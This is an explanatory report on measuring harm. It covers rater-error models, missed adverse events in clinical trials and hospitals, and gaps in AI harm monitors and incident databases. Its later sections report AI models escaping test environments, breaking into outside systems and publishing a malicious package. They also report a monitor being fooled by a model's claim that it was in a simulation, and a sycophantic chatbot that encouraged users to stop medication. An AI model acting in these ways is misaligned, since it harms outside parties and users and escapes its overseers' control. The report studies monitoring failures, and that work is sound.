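All of these methods require choosing whom to trust before looking at the labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, instead proposed a way to estimate each rater's accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. Their data came from five anaesthetists who read standard forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* still uses these ratings as a worked example.

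The method starts with a rough guess, such as the share of raters who chose each category for a patient. It then alternates between two steps:

1. **Estimate each rater's error rates.** Treat the current guesses about the patients as correct, and calculate how often each anaesthetist gives each rating to patients in each true category. Also calculate how common each category is.
2. **Estimate the true labels.** Treat these error rates as correct, and calculate the probability that each patient belongs in each category.

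The new probabilities lead to new error rates, and the steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. If each rater gives one rating $y_{ij}$ per patient, the formula for the second step is

$$T_{ic} = \frac{p_c \prod_j e^{(j)}_{c,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_d p_d \prod_j e^{(j)}_{d,\,y_{ij}}}$$

Here, $T_{ic}$ is the probability that patient $i$ belongs in category $c$, $p_c$ is the share of all patients in that category, and $e^{(j)}_{ck}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives the rating $k$ to a patient whose true category is $c$. The first step estimates the error rates from the current probabilities:

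$$e^{(j)}_{ck} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=k} T_{ic}}{\sum_i T_{ic}}$$

Suppose that three people review transcripts, of which 10% are harmful, and that the method has arrived at these estimates:

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 95% |
| Ben | 60% | 99% |
| Carla | 60% | 80% |

If only Carla flags a transcript, the probability that it is harmful is about 1%. If only Ben flags it, the probability is about 26%, because Ben almost never raises a false alarm. A majority vote would label both transcripts harmless. The model can also correct for a rater's consistent bias. If one anaesthetist always rates patients one step too healthy, those ratings are as informative as correct ones once the model has learned the bias.

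The method generally needs more than two ratings per case to estimate the error rates without further assumptions. AI developers can apply the same method to labels from crowd workers, and the data-labelling company Toloka includes it in its software documentation.

The main weakness is the assumption that raters err independently once the true category is fixed. If a transcript is harmless, for example, one reviewer's false alarm must not make another's more likely. This assumption is doubtful even for the anaesthetists, because they all read the same forms. If a form left out a patient's heart condition, all five could make the same mistake.

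When raters share mistakes, the model becomes overconfident. Suppose 1% of transcripts are harmful, and three LLM judges each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If all three flag a transcript and their errors are independent, the probability of harm is 84%. But if the three judges always give the same answer, the second and third add no information, and the probability is only about 7%. The model may also estimate higher accuracy for the less accurate raters. If three judges miss the same kind of harm and one clinician catches it, the model will tend to treat the judges' answer as correct and count the clinician's as an error.

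Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, applied a model from the same family to 480 deaths at a hospital in Ottawa, each rated by four physicians. The model sorted the deaths into two groups, and the researchers called the smaller one, with 8.4% of deaths, "possibly preventable". They had to choose this name themselves because such a model groups cases with similar patterns of ratings but doesn't identify what the cases have in common.

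The group's name may be too strong, because even in this group a physician had a 50% chance of putting the likelihood of prevention in the lowest quarter of the scale. By the model's estimate, a single physician had a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 99.4%. At those rates, one physician would undercount the deaths in this group, the opposite of Hayward and Hofer's result. A physician overcounts when false alarms outnumber missed cases, and whether they do here depends on whether the group really consists of preventable deaths.

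The physicians could also have made the same mistakes, because all four read the same summary of each case and knew that the patient had died. Knowing about the death can make an earlier decision look worse than it was.

### What caused the harm

Agreement on cause is low partly because clinicians cannot see what would have happened to the patient without the drug. *Evaluation of the Value of Attribution in the Interpretation of Adverse Event Data* (Hillman et al., 2010) examined these judgements for 398 patients who had received a placebo in two cancer trials. Without knowing who was on placebo, clinicians judged nearly half of the adverse events to be at least possibly related to the study drug. When a patient had the same event at several visits, the judgement changed at least once in about a third of cases.

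"Possibly related" is a low bar, and clinicians may reasonably choose it when a patient has a good chance of being on the real drug. Expecting side effects can also cause some of them. But the study shows that these labels can't serve as a reference standard for cause. Clinicians applied them to so many events in people who took no drug that the labels can't separate real drug effects from symptoms of cancer. Trials avoid the problem by comparing how often an event occurs with the drug and with the placebo.

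A reviewer who reads about a suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot has no such comparison. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy argue that ChatGPT contributed to his death. OpenAI denied causing his death in its response that November, saying that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

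These positions partly answer different questions. Whether the chatbot encouraged him is a factual question that the transcripts can largely settle. The number of referrals isn't enough to settle it, because a chatbot can suggest a crisis line in one reply and say something dangerous in the next. The severity of the replies is also separate from the severity of the outcome. As Manaseki-Holland and colleagues point out, physicians tend to judge care more harshly when they know it ended badly. Reviewers should therefore grade the replies before they learn what happened to the user.

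It is much harder to tell from the text whether he would have lived without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With so many users at risk, some would die by suicide after using ChatGPT even if it had no effect on anyone. ChatGPT may still have affected this boy, and it may have harmed some users and helped others.

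It is fairer to score a monitor on whether it finds replies that encourage self-harm, a question much like the one Mengesha and colleagues asked about incident reports. Its developer should not score it on whether it correctly identifies the cause of a death. Evidence on cause would have to come from comparing groups, such as users who happened to get an old or a new version of a model. Even those comparisons would need very large numbers of users, because suicide is rare.

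### One true label or the full spread

When experts still disagree after all this, a developer can settle on one label for each case or keep the full spread of labels as the target. Suppose six of ten experts consider a reply harmful. With a single label, the reply counts as harmful, and the best score a monitor can give it is 1. With the spread as the target, the best score is 0.6. A monitor that gives 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 against the single label and zero against the spread, and these errors are swapped for a monitor that gives 1.

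The case for a single label is strongest when experts disagree about a matter of fact. An agent either sent a file to an outside address or did not, and an expert who overlooked the relevant line in the log made a mistake. Oversight probably also explains many of the symptoms that only one of Fairchild and colleagues' reviewers noticed. Keeping both labels in such cases would preserve the mistake and train the monitor to give an uncertain answer where a definite one is available. A single label also makes someone responsible for deciding and lets a developer apply the same rule to every case.

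The case for scoring a monitor against the spread of expert grades is strongest when experts understand a reply in the same way but value different things. Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed the three psychiatrists who had disagreed about chatbots' replies and found that each had a coherent approach. One put safety first, another focused on keeping the user engaged, and the third paid more attention to cultural context. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such grades produces an arithmetic compromise that hides these differences. A reply that gets a 1 from one psychiatrist and a 5 from another has the same average as a reply that both grade as 3, even though the two replies are very different.

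Manaseki-Holland and colleagues reach a related conclusion about preventable deaths. They found no evidence that reviewers' estimates are more than a ranking, so they object to choosing a cut-off and counting the deaths above it as truly preventable. They would rather ask reviewers how good the care was and use the answers to compare hospitals.

With few raters, the spread of ratings is mostly noise. If 30% of all qualified experts would consider a reply harmful, three randomly chosen experts will all call it harmless about a third of the time. The spread also mixes real differences of opinion with lapses of attention. One way to separate the two is to have the same person rate some cases twice, as one of the anaesthetists did. If raters often contradict themselves, much of the spread is error. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues could not separate the two because no reviewer had rated the same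 death twice.

A single label suits decisions that need a definite answer, such as whether an agent broke a rule or whether a company must report an incident. The spread of expert ratings is more useful for deciding which conversations a person should review, since a reply that four in ten clinicians consider dangerous deserves attention even though most do not. The spread is also useful for testing whether a monitor gives appropriately uncertain severity ratings.

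In both cases, developers should store every rater's original label, because they can't recover the individual labels from a majority vote.

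## Why many clinical harms are never recorded

Experts can only label harms that somebody has recorded. Coverage, the share of harms that are recorded, is often low in medicine, even in carefully run trials. Harms are lost at several points between the patient and the final report.

### Symptoms that physicians don't record

*Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment* (Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues, 2015) compared what 1,090 patients and their physicians reported in three randomised trials. Most patients had advanced lung cancer, and the rest had early breast cancer. At the end of each three- or four-week treatment cycle, physicians recorded the worst grade of each side effect on a form that already listed the six symptoms below. Patients rated how much they had had each symptom in the past week on a questionnaire, from "not at all" to "very much".

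A symptom counted as missed if the patient reported it at least once in the first three cycles and the physician graded it 0 every time. The percentages are shares of the patients who reported the symptom, not of all 1,090.

| Symptom | Patients who reported it | Physicians missed | Physicians missed when the patient answered "very much" | Cases that only the physician reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
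| Loss of appetite | 679 | 74.4% | 50.0% | 28 |
| Constipation | 554 | 69.3% | 44.2% | 32 |
| Hair loss | 552 | 65.2% | 42.7% | 15 |
| Diarrhea | 388 | 50.8% | 24.1% | 57 |
| Vomiting | 283 | 47.3% | 13.0% | 107 |
| Nausea | 654 | 40.7% | 25.8% | 100 |

This way of counting is generous to the physicians. If a patient had severe nausea in the first cycle and the physician recorded none until the third, and then only as mild, the nausea still counts as caught. When Di Maio and colleagues counted each cycle separately, the share that physicians missed was higher for every symptom.

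The patients' reports were incomplete too. Physicians recorded vomiting in 256 patients, 107 of whom never reported it. This is probably because vomiting is most common in the first days after treatment and the questionnaire covered only the last week of the cycle. Of the 390 patients who vomited according to either source, physicians recorded 66% and patients reported 73%.

Di Maio and colleagues suggest several reasons why physicians miss symptoms. Physicians may pay less attention to a mild symptom that won't change the treatment. Patients may assume that the physician already knows about their symptoms from the questionnaire, or they may say little about side effects because they care more about whether the treatment is working.

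One of the trials suggests that physicians are more likely to miss side effects they don't expect. It compared chemotherapy, which often causes nausea and vomiting, with erlotinib, a pill that often causes diarrhea. Physicians missed a larger share of nausea and vomiting in patients on erlotinib, and a larger share of diarrhea in patients on chemotherapy. They may have found mainly what they were looking for, or the unexpected symptoms may have been milder and easier to miss. If expectations matter, the record will be least complete for the surprising side effects of new drugs, which physicians most need to learn about.

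*Under-reporting of subjective symptoms and its prognostic value* (Gallo and Chiodini, 2024) reports similar results from 12 trials. Of 3,792 patients with advanced cancer, 2,603 had enough data. Physicians missed between 52.7% (nausea) and 80.5% (loss of appetite) of the symptoms that patients reported. The same institute in Naples ran both sets of trials, and some patients probably appear in both analyses, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

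*Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity* (Filis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study from a different group of hospitals. It covers 1,566 women in Sweden, Germany and Austria who were having one of two chemotherapy schedules for early breast cancer. Weighted kappa for agreement between clinicians and patients ranged from 0.04 to 0.37 in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 0.07 to 0.34.

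These low kappas don't show how many symptoms clinicians missed. Halfway through the more intensive schedule, kappa for whether a symptom was present at all was 0.35 for diarrhea and 0.09 for fatigue. But by the published counts, clinicians missed 66% of the diarrhea cases that patients reported (95 of 144) and 24% of the fatigue cases (129 of 542). Kappa was low for fatigue partly because nearly every woman had it.

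Clinicians also sometimes reported symptoms that patients did not. Halfway through the standard schedule, clinicians recorded nausea in 182 women who reported none, while 98 women reported nausea that clinicians had not recorded. Those 182 women were 26% of the 705 in that comparison, although Filis and colleagues write that clinicians gave the higher rating in fewer than 5% of observations.

### When a mismatch is not an omission

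Some researchers reply that patients and clinicians measure different things, so a gap between them doesn't prove that anyone overlooked a harm. Filis and colleagues partly accept this. Their questionnaire covered one week, while the clinicians' grades covered a whole cycle. The questionnaire also had no question about mouth sores, so they compared clinicians' grades for mouth sores with patients' answers about a dry mouth. Clinicians appeared to miss mouth sores more than any other symptom, but because of this mismatch, the result is weak evidence that they were inattentive.

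A study of children with cancer shows that people can disagree even when they use matching scales. David Freyer and colleagues collected ratings from 438 groups, each made up of a child, a clinician and a caregiver, according to The ASCO Post's *Concordance in Symptomatic Adverse Event Reporting by Children, Clinicians, and Caregivers*. Clinicians consistently graded symptoms lower than the child did, and caregivers often graded them higher. Caregivers presumably watch a sick child closely, so inattention can't explain all of the disagreement.

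This reply weakens some of the figures more than others. The kappas can't measure omission, because they also fall when clinicians report more than patients or when the two groups answer different questions. The figures for loss of appetite are also doubtful. Advanced cancer often causes it, and some physicians may have left it out because they did not blame the treatment. Strictly, an adverse event counts whatever its cause, but a physician filling in a form about a drug's toxicity may not apply that definition.

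The best evidence of real omissions comes from the cases in which Di Maio and colleagues' patients answered "very much". For vomiting, diarrhea and nausea, physicians recorded no symptom in 13.0% to 25.8% of these cases, even though the mildest form of each should have received grade 1. The difference in time periods can't explain these omissions, because the physicians' period included the patients' week. Physicians also recorded no hair loss in 42.7% of the cases that patients rated as severe, which is hard to explain as a difference in perspective because a physician can see hair loss. In the ten-country trial by Wintner and colleagues, raters recorded more mild problems when they saw patients' answers, which also suggests that clinicians overlook some symptoms.

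In the 12 pooled trials, patients who reported loss of appetite, vomiting or fatigue tended to die sooner, even after Gallo and Chiodini adjusted for age, sex and general condition. But survival was not associated with whether the physician had missed a symptom. These trials therefore give no evidence that the omissions shortened lives, though the omissions do distort what future patients learn about side effects.

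### Harms that nobody asks about

Di Maio and colleagues suspect that physicians ask about side effects too generally, without going through the list on the form. In a 2006 randomised trial by Bent and colleagues, patients who received a checklist of possible side effects reported far more of them than patients who answered an open-ended question.

More reports are not necessarily more accurate, because a checklist also reminds people of headaches and poor sleep that they would have had anyway. A trial can correct for this by giving the same checklist to a placebo group, but a hospital that switches to a checklist may appear to have become more dangerous even if it has not.

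A harm can also look rare merely because staff don't have to report it. *Accuracy of Adverse Event Ascertainment in Clinical Trials* (2016) compared two trials that gave identical chemotherapy to children with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, but had different reporting requirements. The reported rates of some side effects differed significantly, and the differences matched which side effects each trial had singled out for attention. The children were not randomly assigned to the trials, so other differences may have contributed. An AI monitor can likewise make a harm look rare if its rubric has no category for it.

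### Harms that stay in the patient's chart

Even when a clinician notices a harm and writes it down, it may not reach the trial database, because research staff usually have to find it in the chart, grade it and enter it by hand. To measure how much staff miss, reviewers for the same 2016 paper read the charts of 204 children at 14 hospitals, covering 758 courses of chemotherapy, and looked for 12 kinds of adverse event. They then checked whether the trial's reports included what they had found.

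The reports had a sensitivity below 50% for eight of the 12 events. They did much better on a type of bloodstream infection that the trial had targeted, with a sensitivity of 78.3% and a precision of 98.1%. Precision was above 75% for only six of the 12 events, so the reports contained a fair number of false or misgraded events.

These comparisons avoid the problem of patients and clinicians having different perspectives, because the chart and the report both come from the clinical side. The missing events included severe ones. *Accuracy Of Adverse Event Reporting Compared To Patient Chart Abstraction*, an early analysis of 99 children at five hospitals, looked only for events of grade 3 or above. It found that trial reports included 21.7% of the courses with severe pain and 25.3% of those with dangerously low oxygen. These early figures are rough, however. The analysis estimated the sensitivity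 for the targeted infection at 49.2%, far below the 78.3% in the larger study.

Laboratory results showed the widest gap between manual and automated reporting. Miller, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Using electronic medical record data to report laboratory adverse events*, studied 12 laboratory events in children at one hospital who had taken part in two trials. Manual reports had a sensitivity of 0% to 21.1%, depending on the event. A program that took the results from the hospital's electronic records had a sensitivity and precision above 98.2% for every event.

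The program did so well because these grades are numerical thresholds, and nobody has to judge how the patient feels. The hard part for people is the volume, since staff have to look through every blood test in a course of chemotherapy and sometimes compare a value with the normal range for the child's age. Miller, Getz and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Health Record Data Extraction and Curation Using ExtractEHR*, describe how the software works:

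1. It extracts the test results for the right patients and dates. Staff at each hospital first have to match the software's list of tests to the names that their hospital uses.
2. It removes duplicates and false results. A potassium reading can be too high because blood cells burst in the sample, for example, and some abnormal values are suspect because they return to normal within an hour.
3. It compares each remaining value with the CTCAE thresholds and assigns a grade.

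The 98.2% figure shows that the software finds and grades recorded results about as well as a careful person. The human reviewers who set the reference standard relied on the same charts as the software, so the figure doesn't account for harms that went unrecorded because nobody ordered the blood test.

In *Rates of Laboratory Adverse Events by Course in Pediatric Leukemia*, Miller, Getz and colleagues (2022) then used the software on 1,077 patients at three hospitals. They limited it to 22 events with numerical definitions, leaving out high blood sugar and grade 4 anemia because the CTCAE doesn't define these by laboratory values alone. They assumed that an event had not occurred if the patient wasn't tested for it during a course of treatment.

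The largest discrepancy was for severe rises in ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, during the maintenance phase of treatment for acute lymphoblastic leukemia. The software found such a rise in 88 of 139 patients in one trial (63%). The trial's final report listed 21 cases among 2,956 patients (1%). Those patients included the same 139, so the report must have left out at least 67 of their 88 cases. A physician who relied on the report would wrongly tell families that severe ALT rises were rare.

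Automation is harder when no number defines the harm, as with typhlitis, a dangerous inflammation of the bowel in patients with very few infection-fighting white blood cells. *Automated Ascertainment of Typhlitis From the Electronic Health Record* (Miller, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that trial reports captured only 37% of cases. The paper's algorithm looked for a combination of antibiotics, a low white cell count and a clinical note that mentioned typhlitis without ruling it out. It caught more cases than manual reporting and left far fewer charts for people to check. But it can only detect a case if a clinician suspected typhlitis and named it in a note.

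Using existing data can also reduce missed events while adding false positives. In the 2016 study, hospital billing records had a sensitivity above 50% for nine of the 12 events, better than the trial reports, but their precision was below 75% for ten. Laboratory cultures did much better on the targeted bloodstream infection, with a sensitivity of 92.3% and a precision of 97.3%. The accuracy of an automated search therefore depends on how directly its records capture harm, and bills do so much less directly than blood cultures.

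### Harms that hospitals don't regard as harm

Staff may know exactly what happened to a patient and still not record it as harm. Reviewers for the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) read the medical records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. All were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The reviewers found 299 harm events. The office then asked the hospitals whether their own incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured these events, and received answers about 266.

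The title of HHS OIG's resulting July 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, may understate the problem. Hospitals failed to capture 49% of the 266 events, and the office could not tell whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals definitely captured only 94 events, or 35%, so the true capture rate is between 35% and 51%. The 266 events also exclude any harms that nobody wrote in the medical record.

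Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. Another 18% were of a kind the hospital did not routinely capture. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. For symptoms, however, Di Maio and colleagues found that physicians missed fewer of the worst cases.

Different definitions of harm probably explain some of the gap, but they don't explain all of it. Hospitals could argue that many of these events were known complications of necessary treatment and so should not count as harm. Hospitals missed about 130 of the 266 events, and staff did not consider about 60 of those to be harm. Excluding all 60 still leaves about 70 missed events out of 206, or 34%.

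Excluding known complications also hides changes in how often they occur. A hospital that records an infection only when somebody has made an obvious mistake can't notice that its infection rate has doubled. HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions and build a shared taxonomy of patient harm, similar to what the CTCAE provides for cancer trials. The agencies agreed with the recommendation, but OIG still listed it as unimplemented in 2026.

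The miss rate was even higher, at 86%, in HHS OIG's 2012 report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, which studied patients who left hospital in October 2008. The fall from 86% to 49% probably exaggerates the improvement, because the earlier study counted an event as captured only if it was in an incident reporting system, while the later one also counted other kinds of surveillance. Of the 94 events captured in the later study, hospitals had flagged 54% in reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. HHS OIG writes in *Adverse Events* only that hospitals "may have improved".

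The main reason for missing events seems to have changed less. In the 2012 report, staff had not considered 61% of all harm events reportable, about 71% of those they missed. Another 25% of all harm events were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported that time.

A hospital may capture an event without learning from it. HHS OIG had enough information about 48 of the 94 captured events to tell whether the hospital had investigated. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48, and 11 of the investigations led to improvements, such as staff training or closer monitoring.

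*Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but they reported only five. Confusion about the rules probably contributed to the underreporting. One hospital did not report a gut infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the office's physicians determined that it developed more than three days after admission. Yet two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths, including one in which a patient with dying bowel tissue waited five days for surgery.

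Hospitals voluntarily reported another seven events to accreditation bodies, states, professional groups and others. In total, outside organisations are known to have received reports of 12 of the 266 harms, or about 5%. This excludes any reports to patient safety organisations, because the law protects those reports from disclosure.

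## What AI monitors and incident databases miss

AI harm monitors miss harms in much the same ways as clinical trials and hospitals do. A monitor may not detect a harm, may have no category for it, or may record it where nobody acts on it. A study of an agent that takes coffee orders shows these failures unusually clearly, because its logs record both what an LLM judge wrote and what happened next.

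### An ordering agent and its judge

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined the automated checks on a deployed agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions and places the order once the customer confirms it. A test program generated the conversations for a Singapore coffee brand. It deliberately included many awkward situations, such as cancellations and complicated diets, so problems were probably more common than among real customers.

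An LLM judge gave each round a separate pass or fail for whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone of voice and personalised the service. The judge could also note a suspected bug. A separate automated "gate" decided whether the round passed overall.

People then read the full conversations and the agent's actions. In one batch, they found nine recurring problems, and the automated checks had caught two of them (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 rounds, they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had passed every round. With so few defects, the gate's true catch rate could be as high as 14%.

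Zhang and colleagues credit the gate with the two catches, but this is doubtful. According to their numbering, the smaller batch is part of the larger one, in which the gate failed no items. The catches may have come from the judge's marks instead.

Most of the defects were service errors, such as quoting a wrong total or losing track of which order the customer was confirming, but a few could hurt someone. The judge classified one of these as a brand voice problem. In that scenario, a customer with a full cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy first.

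The logs of another 220 rounds show why so little got through. The judge wrote a bug note in 125 of them. By a keyword count, 114 of these notes were about order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the judge had recorded 113 of those under brand voice. The gate passed all 220 rounds because it never read the judge's marks or notes. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded.

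Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects and that the rubric and the gate then discarded its findings. The logs clearly support the claim about the gate, but the claim about the judge is weaker because nobody checked whether its 125 notes were correct. The judge wrote notes in 57% of rounds, but two people who independently read 80 sampled rounds found defects in only 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them. Unless those 80 rounds had unusually few defects or both people missed many, many of the judge's notes were false alarms.

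Zhang and colleagues recommend that a bug note be enough to fail a round, a rule that would have failed more than half of these rounds. Before adopting it, a developer should measure what share of the notes are correct.

### Not noticed, not named or not passed on

A monitor that misses a harm may need different information. A judge that reads only the agent's latest reply, however capable, can't detect that the cart contains a drink nobody ordered, because the evidence is several turns back. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the judge how the cart and the open order changed during the conversation.

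But more text can also make a monitor worse. The Anthropic monitor that accepted Claude Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when its input included the model's reasoning. It flagged about 50% when staff removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.

When a category is missing, the monitor may describe a harm correctly, but nobody can count it. Across all batches, people found 30 recurring problems with the ordering agent. Half concerned matters the judge's rubric did not cover: keeping track of the order, respecting limits such as the need for confirmation, recovering from misunderstandings, and safety. Anyone who looked only at the judge's marks would have thought the agent's main problem was its tone.

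Human reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Reviewers of flags for harmful behaviour could make the same mistake, especially if most of the flags they see are false alarms.

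A single sensitivity figure can't distinguish these failures. To find the cause, a developer can trace a harm that people have confirmed through the logs, checking whether the monitor recorded anything about it, which label it used and who received the result.

### Harms outside the transcript

Some harms happen after the conversation ends. If a user stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice and falls ill a week later, the transcript contains the advice but not the illness. Agent transcripts can also fail to show harm. Anthropic's monitor would have flagged a break-in by an unreleased research model, but probably only because the model noticed and wrote down the harm it had caused. Anthropic suggests that the harm was hard to detect from the rest of the transcript.

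The people affected can fill part of this gap. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it too agreeable. OpenAI had not found the problem in its tests before the release. Users complained online that the chatbot encouraged people to stop their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

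Social media worked here because the problem was widespread and made for striking posts. Dai and colleagues propose a permanent channel for users' reports, similar to the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, so that users also report problems they would be less likely to post about. This channel would still miss harms that users don't recognise.

Harm can also build up over several conversations, none of which looks alarming on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a user might show subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and make an ordinary-looking request in another. OpenAI trained a model to write "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. The company keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

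OpenAI's updates improved ChatGPT's rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others in difficult internal tests that spread the risk over several conversations. OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If these are relative gains, 39% could mean a rise from 50% to about 70% or from 10% to 14%. The figures also don't measure how often a monitor catches a dangerous pattern.

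The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes that could affect later conversations. They cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time would still miss slower harms, such as a user's growing emotional reliance on a chatbot.

Finally, monitors can't catch problems in traffic they don't cover. By August 2026, Anthropic was monitoring its staff's coding agents, but it admitted that this monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run in other companies' test environments. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

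### How the Claude intrusions came to light

The four intrusions into outside systems that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 all happened in this poorly monitored area. The following dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the later alignment assessment.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
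| From April | Three other Claude models do the same in separate incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its old transcripts |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its evaluation partner and the affected organisations |
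| 30 July | Anthropic publishes the three incidents |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident while collecting transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator |

So no monitor at Anthropic flagged the incidents. The company searched only because a competitor had disclosed something similar, and it found the first three incidents within two days. The earliest of these three had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January incident for about seven.

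The affected organisations had not noticed either. The software repository PyPI took about an hour to automatically remove the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published. But the removal evidently did not lead anyone to Anthropic, which learned of the incident only through its own review. An outside system can therefore detect a harmful act without anyone identifying it as an AI incident.

Anthropic later tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents from its July disclosure. New monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment caught them reliably, but staff built these monitors after learning about the incidents. The classifiers that screen ordinary users' requests for cyberattacks would also have blocked all three. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much, and here the instructions for the exercise triggered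 them before the model had done anything.

A third system, which blocks dangerous actions by coding agents, would have stopped 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident. It would have stopped only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because that transcript looked unusually like a normal exercise. A monitor that allows for legitimate security tests can easily miss one that has gone wrong.

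### What reaches an incident database

Incident databases cover AI systems from many developers, including those that don't publish their own reviews, but a harm has to pass more steps to get in. Mengesha and colleagues list six: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the report must reach the database, and the report must fit the database's definition. If 70% of the harms reaching each step passed it, about 12% would pass all six.

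The two main databases collect cases differently. People submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. By mid-2026, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Its contents therefore depend partly on the interests and reading habits of a fairly small group.

The OECD's monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, some of them duplicates. The system processes news in four-day windows, so it can count one event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

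Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

Both databases over-represent sudden, dramatic harms that English-language media report. They are much less likely to include a credit-scoring system that quietly disadvantages people in certain neighbourhoods for years, because there may be no single victim with the evidence or money to bring a case.

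### Reporting, use and harm

A rising number of incidents can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it or that people report more of its harms. In symbols,

$$N = E \times h \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of harms in the database, $E$ is exposure (the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations), $h$ is the rate of harm per opportunity, and $r$ is the share of harms that reach the database.

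Mengesha and colleagues separate these factors by defining a precise question and then estimating total harm and exposure for two periods. They use the databases mainly as a lower limit on harm and combine other sources to make the estimates. If harm grows faster than exposure, each use has become more dangerous.

For chatbots and self-harm, they multiplied the estimated number of Americans who used chatbots each week by OpenAI's figure for the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%), and then by the share of undesirable replies in OpenAI's tests.

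| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

By this estimate, total harm rose while harm per conversation fell. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". They gave this label a probability of 59%, after allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. They gave 10% to "escalating", which means that harm per use is growing, and 32% to the trend being too unclear to classify.

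The harmful share of 60% is almost certainly too high for ordinary use, because OpenAI's tests used deliberately hard conversations. The trend is also less certain than it looks, because the whole improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots improved just as much, and that the 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, applies to both years.

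### Whether trends are more reliable than totals

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals because stable biases cancel out. The formula shows why. Dividing one year's count by the previous year's gives

$$\frac{N_2}{N_1} = \frac{E_2}{E_1} \times \frac{h_2}{h_1} \times \frac{r_2}{r_1}$$

If a database misses 99% of harms in each of two years, the missing harms don't affect the trend between them. But if the rate of harm per conversation falls by 45% while lawsuits and press coverage double the chance that a harm gets reported, reports per conversation rise by 10%, and chatbots appear to have become more dangerous.

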